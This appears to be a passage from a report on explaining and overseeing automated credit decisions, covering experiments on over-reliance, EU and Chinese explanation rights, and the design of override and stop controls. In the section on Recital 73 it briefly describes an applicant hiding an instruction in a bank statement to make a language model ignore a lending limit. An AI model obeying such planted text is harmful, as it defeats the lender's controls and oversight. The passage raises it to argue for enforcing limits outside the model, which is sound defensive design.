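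The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is among the best evidence for explanations, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the analysis left out simple predictive models, which would include many credit-scoring systems. A larger gain does not prove that people caught more of the AI's mistakes, because they may simply have accepted more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as with the loan officer's rise from 74% to 82%.

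A second analysis suggests that explanations might help when people also learn the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's group. They looked for *synergy*, where people and AI together do better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues treat as the most demanding standard for effective oversight. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31, but it did better by 0.30 when they also learned the right answer after each case.

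The second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48 based on only 24 results. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the contrast may have other causes. Still, Berger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that people who learn the outcome can discover which reasons go with good advice and which go with bad advice.

Lending offers little of this feedback because the lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could partly make up for this by training officers on past cases with known outcomes.

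### Designs that reduce over-reliance

Some experiments have found ways to help people catch more of an AI's mistakes. In the last apartment experiment, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment was unusual. With the warning, people who saw the formula no longer did worse than those who didn't see it. The lender's software could flag applicants who differ from most people in the training data, such as someone with 15 years in a profession and one year with an employer.

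Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people rated the most effective designs worst. A provider that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore easily reject the most effective ones.

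Explanations can also help when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people in five studies to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, and made little difference on easy mazes. The loan officer can check almost nothing from "Debt: −15". With a link from the debt figure to the loans behind it, the officer could see within seconds that the lender had counted one loan twice.

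Explaining where the AI is weak may also help. Tobias Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI in a control task. For the lender, this could be a note that the model often wrongly refuses self-employed applicants.

More explanation does not reliably help. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answered people's questions about an AI's advice, and concluded that over-reliance increased partly because people felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) warns that people may also ignore explanations that don't answer their questions and then follow the AI blindly. Sarkar (2024) suggests using a language model's stated reasons to prompt critical thinking instead of treating them as an account of how the model works. The lender could, for instance,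 ask a language model for the best case against each refusal, but it would still have to test whether this improved officers' decisions.

### The dispute over explanation duties

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right, so the law would seem to protect them while leaving them to do the work. On this view, explanation duties mainly produce reassurance and paperwork. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues similarly argue that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system look safe without showing that the person has any effect. They cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies help public bodies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

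Defenders of explanation duties rely less on each reader understanding the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that explanations can help people contest a decision or get a different one next time without revealing how the model works inside. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski sees individual explanations as one part of a system of accountability that also includes companies' internal processes and outside review. A duty to explain refusals might push a lender to examine its model and fix faults that applicants would never notice.

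The experiments support the critics' claim that explanations can reassure people without helping them. Empty explanations satisfied people as much as useful ones, and fraud reviewers became more confident without becoming more accurate. But the useful explanations of Social Security did improve people's results, so the experiments don't support the stronger claim that explanations are always useless. None of the experiments tested whether explanation laws mostly produce paperwork, which would require studying what companies do after such a law comes into force.

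These experiments do not directly test whether people can contest a decision either. There is some reason for optimism, because contesting often depends on facts about the applicant. If the refusal letter gives the applicant's debt ratio as 60% and the applicant has just paid off a loan, they can object without understanding the model. Chromik and colleagues note that people overrate their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts. Contesting a refusal is much harder when every figure is correct and the fault lies in how the model weighs them.

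Evidence that explanations help people find errors is mixed. When Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the explanation method LIME in 2016, they showed 27 graduate students a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the students trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. This suggests that explanations can help technically trained people find a fault, although the explanations in this test highlighted a single, obvious clue. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, whose work Chromik's group summarises, found that even data scientists often took the output of interpretability tools at face value and missed problems in the data or model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal a misleading clue when testers do not already know what to look for.

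Unlike the loan officer, developers can compare thousands of decisions, change an input and run the model again. This is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The case for explanation duties is therefore stronger when it rests on finding wrong facts and debugging models than on an officer reading a chart. A company that wants to rely on the officer should have to show that the chart helps them.

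### A test that a provider could run

Neither the AI Act nor China's ethics review measures expressly require such a test, but its results could help a provider under both. In the EU, they would be evidence that overseers can interpret the system's output. In China, they could help persuade ethics reviewers that the explanations are effective. In their review from Wuhan University, *Explainability Research on Intelligent Decision-making from the Perspective of Human-computer Interaction*, Wu, Liu and Leng (2025) recommend testing the effects of explanations as one way to improve them.

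Suppose the company that built the lender's model recruits 90 loan officers from several banks. Real officers are better participants than online workers, who tended to benefit less from AI in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. The company randomly assigns the officers to three groups of 30. Everyone sees the application and the model's recommendation. The first group sees nothing else, the second also sees the explanation the company plans to sell, and the third sees an empty explanation in the same layout, such as "the model considered the applicant's data". Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

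Each officer reviews 100 recommended refusals. Ten are wrong, the same proportion as at the lender. At 96 seconds each, the reviews take two hours and 40 minutes. The officers know that some recommendations are wrong but not how many. If their employer plans to train them with feedback, all three groups should receive that training before the test.

Ordinary repayment records cover only approved applicants, so the company cannot take the wrong refusals from them. It has to plant them, starting with applications that several experienced underwriters agree should succeed. In five of the ten, it introduces a data error that leads the model to refuse, such as counting a loan twice. The other five are applications that the model refuses because of its own weaknesses, such as treating someone who has changed employers as new to the profession. The company's software must generate the explanations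 for all ten, since a person might make the mistakes too obvious.

After the review, the officers rate their understanding and predict the model's decisions on 20 new applications. They then see their results and rate their understanding again. The predictions come after the review because predicting the model's decisions first may pull people's own judgement towards them, as the researchers suspected in the apartment experiments.

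For each group, the company counts the wrong refusals that officers caught and the correct refusals that they overturned. Thirty officers with ten planted errors each give 300 chances to catch an error. That is probably enough to detect an improvement if officers catch two more errors each on average, but not if they catch only half an error more. A provider with fewer officers could have each of them work under all three conditions in random order, although what they learned under one condition might affect their performance under the next.

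The company should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. One reasonable rule is that the explanation passes only if officers who see it catch, on average, at least two more of the ten wrong refusals than officers without an explanation. They should also catch more than the group with empty explanations, and overturn no more than two extra correct refusals out of 90. If officers catch four wrong refusals with or without the explanation, it has failed, even if those who saw it rate their understanding much higher. The company could then add a warning for unusual applicants or link each reason to its source, and repeat the test with new officers and new cases.

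## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A refused loan applicant sees only the lender's letter, not the loan officer's screen. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to information about fully automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision. China's main rules on the subject are in one article of the Personal Information Protection Law.

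### The GDPR rights

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

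Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked when they collect someone's data.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, which is not binding, and scholars argued for years about what this implied.

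### The dispute of 2017

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*.

The argument against a right to have individual decisions explained relied on the wording and history of the GDPR. Article 22 lists safeguards but not explanation. The European Parliament had proposed including explanation there, but it ended up in the preamble, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so the information they require can only describe how a system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so it should mean the same thing. On this reading, a lender could comply by telling every applicant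 that it considers debt and time in the current job.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it. People who want to contest a refusal need to know the reason for it. Selbst and Powles also doubted that a system's logic could be separated so sharply from its individual decisions, because someone who knows how a model works and which data went into it can often work out the result.

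The sceptics had better evidence about how the text was drafted, but their opponents better explained the right's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) later gave more weight to purpose.

### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how people will behave by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. The agency disclosed her score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret.

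SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about the loan. According to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee took the final step, so there was some human involvement. If both points had succeeded, the woman would have had no automated decision to ask about, because the only decision would have been the bank's, and it would not have counted as automated.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

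Heavy reliance on a score has been hard to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that German courts have since dismissed claims that lacked detail about the score's influence. The courts refuse to presume that a score was decisive, partly because lending rules require banks to consider other factors, such as income and collateral. This puts applicants in a weak position, because they usually don't know how the bank used the score.

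The hypothetical lender calculates its own scores, so the SCHUFA ruling does not directly settle its case. But it shouldn't assume that the loan officer's signature takes its refusals outside Article 22. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, note that lawyers had long accepted that human involvement counts only if the person has the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. A common view before SCHUFA, though, was that automation bias did not matter as long as someone could genuinely review each case. The lender's officer has 96 seconds per refusal, which may be too little for a genuine review.

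The CJEU also has to decide how serious the effects must be. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules* describes an online retailer that automatically stopped offering payment by invoice or instalments to customers with poor credit scores, who could still pay by credit card or PayPal. An Austrian consumer association argues that this breaches Article 22. The case, against the retailer Universal Versand, reached the EU's judges in 2025, according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025).

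### What a company must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) goes furthest towards settling the 2017 dispute. A mobile phone company refused to give a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that it had not done so.

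The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. Vienna's city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the 2019 decision, concluded that the agency had done enough, so CK went back to court.

An expert appointed by that court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert thought she should also see other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

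The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

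The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court might accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, proposed such explanations in another 2017 paper with Chris Russell.

The judges' reasoning resembles that of Selbst and Powles. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express a view on it or contest it, so the information they receive must allow them to do both. The ruling settles the main question for decisions covered by Article 22, but it does not create a right to an explanation of every decision involving software.

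The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc explanations. If the lender's software gives debt as the reason when the model relied on the postcode, the lender has not explained the principles it applied, however clear its letter is. But an applicant has little chance of discovering this. The Austrian court had worried that companies could supply false information, and the CJEU only partly addressed this concern. People can check their own data through the ordinary right of access, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the mismatch between CK's good score and the bad assessment. An authority or a court would still have to do most of the testing of whether explanations are faithful to the model.

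#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

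The lender could probably keep its full formula from applicants if it explained their results well, but it could not answer every request with one sentence about confidentiality. The weakness of this arrangement for applicants is that it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

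### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act addresses a gap in the GDPR that arises when a person makes the final decision but relies on a machine's recommendation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then require the deployer to explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main grounds for the decision.

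Under the GDPR, CK was entitled to know how the agency had used her data to reach a result. Article 86 would also require the lender to describe how the model and the officer each contributed to the decision.

Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86 the only true individual right in the Act. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, at least indirectly in response to proposals Wendehorst had drafted. The preamble refers to decisions based "predominantly" on a system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 covers any use that is by nature capable of substantially influencing the result. Otherwise, they reason, it would add almost nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR after SCHUFA. The argument is sensible, but a court could instead follow the preamble's wording.

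They also argue that a deployer's claim to have used a high-risk system only for preparatory work does not remove the right to an explanation, because companies could then avoid giving one whenever they liked. However, there is no such right if the provider has validly exempted the whole system under Article 6(3).

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the lender's refusals are solely automated, the GDPR takes precedence. The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, since people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask about it.

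#### When the right takes effect

The European Union's text of the 2026 amendments postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act but does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that this date is unchanged.

In practice, applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 supports this reading, because its exemption for older systems currently covers every credit model in use. The amendments do not address the question expressly, so a court could disagree.

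If a private lender kept such a model unchanged, its applicants would have no right under Article 86 even after 2027, although they would keep their rights under the GDPR.

#### The Bulgarian phone bill

One case about Article 86 is already before the CJEU. A Bulgarian phone company sued a customer for unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer replied that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, and the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions. In the official notice of the CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), the first question is whether a consumer has a right to know how, and with what parameters, the company generated the invoices.

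Smith (2026) writes in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that this case and another, C-245/25, both involve questions about Article 86, and that neither can succeed on that basis yet. Article 86 would probably not help this customer even after 2027, because calculating phone bills is not a use listed in Annex III.

In July 2025, the Sofia court sent a second request in a case between the same parties. The CJEU rejected it as manifestly inadmissible in *YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) because it contained too little information. That order does not decide the first request. Regulators may provide guidance sooner. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

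### Credit law and the proposed new Article 22

Lenders have a more immediate duty under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can demand a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their own view, and ask for a review. These rights apply even if the processing is only partly automated. The directive will therefore probably help many refused borrowers more than Article 86 will, at least with the ordinary consumer loans it covers.

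In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which now begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions, to list the conditions under which companies may make them. The new text would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would give online lenders a firmer basis for automatic refusals, but applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the remaining parts of the reform is expected in the first half of 2027.

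### Penalties for poor explanations

Regulators have already fined companies for explaining too little. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit score. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not say what had counted against the application. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failings. The main problem in both cases was that the company could not, or would not, give the customer a reason, rather than that it had automated the refusal.

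Authorities can also stop a credit agency from scoring someone. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Austria's authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without their consent. The order protected only the complainant, but an agency that loses several such cases would have to change its process for everyone.

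The AI Act is less clear about penalties here. Its list of breaches that carry the standard fine for high-risk systems does not include Article 86. Member states have to set their own penalties for breaches not on the list, so the penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation could differ between countries.

### Explanation rights in China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. Companies may not use them to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and can refuse to let the company decide by automated means alone.

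Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. Chinese law allows such decisions until the person exercises the right to refuse them, and it lists no contract or consent exceptions to that right. The word "solely" (仅) appears only in the right to refuse. A Chinese applicant could therefore argue that the right to an explanation covers a rejection signed by an officer, without having to show that the officer had no real part in the decision.

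Article 24 gives much less detail about what the explanation must contain. It requires only that the company explain (予以说明), and China has no ruling comparable to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that specifies what this means for a credit score. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45392-2025, covers security requirements for automated decision-making based on personal information. It can help a lender design its process but is not binding.

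Chinese courts have approached the matter partly through contract law. In one case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in 2025, an online platform hid a user's post and penalised the account because its software had classified the text as unlabelled AI output. The court held that the platform, which controlled the software, had to give a reasonable explanation of the result. The platform had not done so, and the user won. A borrower might use the same argument against a lender that suspended an existing credit line. A new applicant would find it harder to use because they have no loan contract to rely on.

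The Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing laws and creates no new ones. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) names the Personal Information Protection Law as one of those existing laws.

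People who sue over harm caused by AI generally have to prove that the defendant was at fault. Courts should consider the system's transparency, its risks, and what the parties could foresee and control, so an opaque model could count against a lender. In copyright cases, Zhao adds, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce records of its training data and how the model operates. The same reasoning would suit a refused borrower, since the lender holds all the evidence about its model, but this provision concerns copyright.

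The general rule does not apply where existing law provides otherwise, and this exception could help applicants. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company whose handling of personal information has infringed someone's rights and caused harm must prove that it was not at fault. An applicant who could show that the lender had used wrong data would therefore be in a better position than one who only thought the model was bad.

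### Couriers and drivers

Delivery couriers and ride-hailing drivers can be subject to automated decisions many times a day, when an app assigns a job, sets the pay or blocks an account. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives them more rights than the GDPR gives a loan applicant. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so workers' rights depend on whether and how their country has done so.

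The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what kinds of data and main parameters these systems use. Workers can obtain an oral or written explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. A worker who asks for a review must receive a precise reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. These protections also cover self-employed workers.

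Chinese rules focus more on the algorithm as a whole. The 2022 rules on algorithm recommendation require platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours, rewards and penalties. Under 2021 guidance, delivery platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" (最严算法) to assess couriers, and should set moderate targets for measures such as punctuality. Ride-hailing platforms should publish how they set prices and show drivers the platform's share of each fare. Other guidance calls on platforms to consult unions or workers' representatives about rules that directly affect workers.

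Suppose an app blocks a courier at noon after several late deliveries. Under the directive, the courier should receive written reasons that day and has a right to a review with a deadline. In China, the courier could try to rely on Article 24, because losing access to work is very probably a major effect, but that article sets no deadline. The Chinese guidance might do more to prevent the problem, since it addresses the delivery times that made the courier late, which an explanation alone would not change.

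### Two versions of the lender's letter

The refused applicant from the scorecard example was eight points short of the cutoff. The lender could send this letter:

> Thank you for your application. Our automated system assessed it using a range of personal and financial data. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria. We cannot give further details for confidentiality reasons.

The lender could send the same letter to all 300 people it refuses that day. The letter gives the applicant nothing to check and no way to object. The lender also treats confidentiality as a complete answer, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out, and the letter conceals the officer's part in the decision. If the applicant asked for reasons and got only this letter, the lender would be in much the same position as the Berlin bank.

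This version is better:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer model gave it 572 points, and we require 580. A loan officer saw the model's recommendation and did not change it. The model used two facts about you. You told us that you have been in your current job for one year, and we calculated from your bank statements that 60% of your monthly income goes to debt payments. Compared with our average applicant, you lost 15 points for your debt payments and 10 for your time in the job. You would have reached 580 points if your debt payments had been 44% of your income, or if you had been in your job for five years. We may change our requirements, so meeting either condition does not guarantee that we will approve a later application. You can reply to this letter if either figure is wrong or leaves out something important, such as earlier work in the same profession. You can also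 reply to give us your view, contest the decision, ask a different loan officer to review it, or request a copy of your data. If you wish, you can complain to the data protection authority.

The second letter identifies the data and their sources, so the applicant can spot an error such as a loan counted twice. It gives the reasons and the reference case behind them. The sentence about 44% and five years follows the CJEU's suggestion to describe how different data would have changed the result. The letter also names the roles of the model and the officer, which covers what Article 86 will require.

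The letter's description of the officer is deliberately modest. An officer with 96 seconds for the file may have "seen" the recommendation, but it would probably be false to say that a specialist had carefully reviewed it. If the lender used the more complex model, which applies a six-point penalty when short tenure is combined with high debt, the letter would also have to mention that combination.

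No single law requires all of this in the first letter. Under the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, the lender must provide much of it only when the applicant asks. Sending it at once spares the lender from answering requests one by one, and the software already has every figure. In China, the lender should add that the applicant can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Lenders in either jurisdiction would be wise to test the letter on a few applicants before adopting it.

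The sentence inviting the applicant to mention earlier work may be the most useful one, because the applicant spent 15 years in the same profession before changing employers. If the reviewing officer adds just four of those years to the one in the current job, the score reaches 580 and the loan is approved, provided that the officer can change the result in the lender's software.

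## Building the controls to override, reverse and stop a system

The refused applicant who scored 572 points replies to the lender's letter and mentions 15 years in the same profession. A second loan officer agrees that some of those years should count and wants to approve the loan. But the officer's software account might lack permission to change the result, or the model might rescore every file overnight and restore the refusal.

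### What the AI Act demands of the controls

Article 14(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight measures that match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system before selling it, when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. If the lender bought its model, the provider could build the button that turns a refusal into an approval. But the provider doesn't control the lender's payment system, so the lender would have to add any delay before money goes out. The provider would still have to identify that measure before the sale.

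In Article 14(3), the condition "when technically feasible" applies only to measures built into the system, not to those the deployer implements. The provider must identify at least one of these two kinds of measure, so a high-risk system that nobody can oversee would appear to breach the Act, however accurate it is.

Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The word "or" is more naturally read as giving the overseer a choice among these options than as allowing the provider to offer only one. Point (e) adds that overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then halt in a *safe state*, meaning that stopping does not itself cause harm.

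These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A bank that scores all its applications in one nightly batch can stop the model by not running the next batch, so a stop button would add little. The bank would still need a way to correct individual results.

The preamble goes further in Recital 73, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, a law firm's online guide. The recital calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator. Whether the system can override a constraint depends largely on where the provider puts it. Suppose the lender uses a language model and instructs it never to approve more than €10,000. The model may misapply the instruction, or an applicant may hide an instruction to ignore the limit in a bank statement. The lender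 could instead have its payment system reject any transfer above €10,000 that lacks a code from an officer's account. The limit would then hold whatever the model does, as long as the model cannot obtain the code.

In a separate guide on oversight, also non-binding, AESIA (2025) treats points (d) and (e) as determining how much oversight people really have. Under the guide, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the mechanisms each level needs. A provider that sells to several banks may therefore have to support both approval in advance and correction afterwards.

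### Four functions and what they need

The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. DIN released the English version in August 2026, with a free table of contents and the full text on sale from €105.20. The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not what a provider must do to comply. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the British standards body BSI, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

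As with the transparency draft, older guidance may cite the oversight draft under a different number. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an overview from a German engineering association, refers to EN 18229-1, which once included oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105. Whatever the final standards require, each of the four functions has basic technical needs.

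#### Disregarding an output

Disregarding an output means leaving it out of the decision. Suppose the officer notices that the bank data in a file belongs to someone else with the same name. The score is worthless, and the officer wants to assess the applicant from payslips instead.

The software has to let the file proceed without a score, so the score cannot be a mandatory field. It also has to keep a discarded score from reaching other programs, such as one that sets the interest rate. If a whole day's data is faulty, a manager should be able to send every affected file to manual assessment at once. An officer who has already seen a discarded score may find it hard to ignore, so the lender could pass the file to a colleague who hasn't seen the score.

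#### Overriding an output

The officer overrides the model by changing its "refuse" to "approve". This works only if the software holds the refusal letter until the officer has had a chance to act and the officer's account has permission to change the result. The lender might limit that permission to loans below a certain amount and send larger ones to a manager. The officer's decision must also take priority when the model next scores the file.

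AESIA recommends recording what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. The lender could also record the officer's reason and the time. These records help in a dispute and can also reveal faults in the model.

Officers may have permission to override a refusal but find the process too cumbersome to use. If accepting a refusal takes one click but overriding it takes four minutes of forms, correcting 30 mistaken refusals would take two hours of an eight-hour day. An officer with 300 files to check will be tempted to let doubtful refusals stand. Providers should therefore time both actions when they test the software.

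#### Reversing an output

Reversing an output means undoing its effects, which the lender must first identify. A refusal may have produced a letter, an entry at a credit agency and a lower limit on the applicant's credit card. Software cannot unsend a letter, so engineers often design a *compensating transaction*, a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Here, this would include a second letter, a correction sent to the credit agency and a restored card limit.

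Suppose the lender discovers on Friday that the model has counted some loans twice since Monday, and that 1,500 people were refused in that time. If the lender stored the inputs, score and model version for each application, it can go back to the previous version, correct the data, rerun the 1,500 applications and contact everyone whose result changes. If it kept only the final decisions, it may have to invite all 1,500 people to apply again.

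Some effects of a refusal can't be reversed. An applicant who needed the loan for a deposit may have lost the flat by Friday. For high-risk uses, AESIA doesn't generally recommend systems that act first and leave people to reverse the action later, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. It usually recommends that a person validate each action beforehand, even when there are many. That protects applicants only if reviewers have enough time, and the lender's officer has just 96 seconds per refusal.

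#### Moving to a safe state

Although the lender's model only produces scores and recommendations, stopping it could interrupt some loans between signing and payment, leaving borrowers with a debt agreement and no money. The software should either complete those loans or cancel them properly, and then hold all new applications.

The lender also needs another way to make decisions. If assessing an application by hand takes 20 minutes, the day's 1,000 applications would take about 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight hours each. Few lenders have that many officers in reserve. This lender could return to its old scorecard, or handle urgent cases by hand and tell everyone else to expect a delay.

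AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. The lender should practise switching to its fallback before it needs to, because an untested fallback may fail too. It should also decide who may restart the model and what they must check first. Deployers have their own legal reason to prepare, since Article 26(5), as VDE summarises it, requires them to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

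### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A sudden halt costs the lender money and causes delays, but in medicine it can injure someone. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the insulin pump in AESIA's example to propose the wrong dose. Switching the pump off can also be dangerous. Insulin pumps deliver small amounts of fast-acting insulin throughout the day, so a person with type 1 diabetes who relies on one has little insulin left in the body soon after it stops. Within hours, they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

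Leaving the pump on can also be dangerous, because if the software is giving too much insulin, the patient's blood sugar may fall to a harmful level. The safe state depends on what has gone wrong. When the sensor fails, a sensible design would disable the automatic adjustments, deliver a fixed background dose that the doctor has set in advance, and sound an alarm. When blood sugar is already too low, the pump might pause delivery for a limited time. A single "off" button could not do both, so the provider has to plan a response to each kind of failure.

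In AESIA's example, a doctor validates or adjusts every proposed dose before the patient receives it. This catches many errors but would be impractical for a pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes, because the doctor would have to approve 288 adjustments a day for each patient.

Driverless vehicles have a similar problem, because a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), a standard for automated vehicles, treats stopping as a planned manoeuvre that ends in a "minimal risk condition". It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and sets out principles for choosing between them. It gives control strategies and test procedures only for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It doesn't cover how the vehicle detects that it needs to stop, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still build a car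 that reacts too late.

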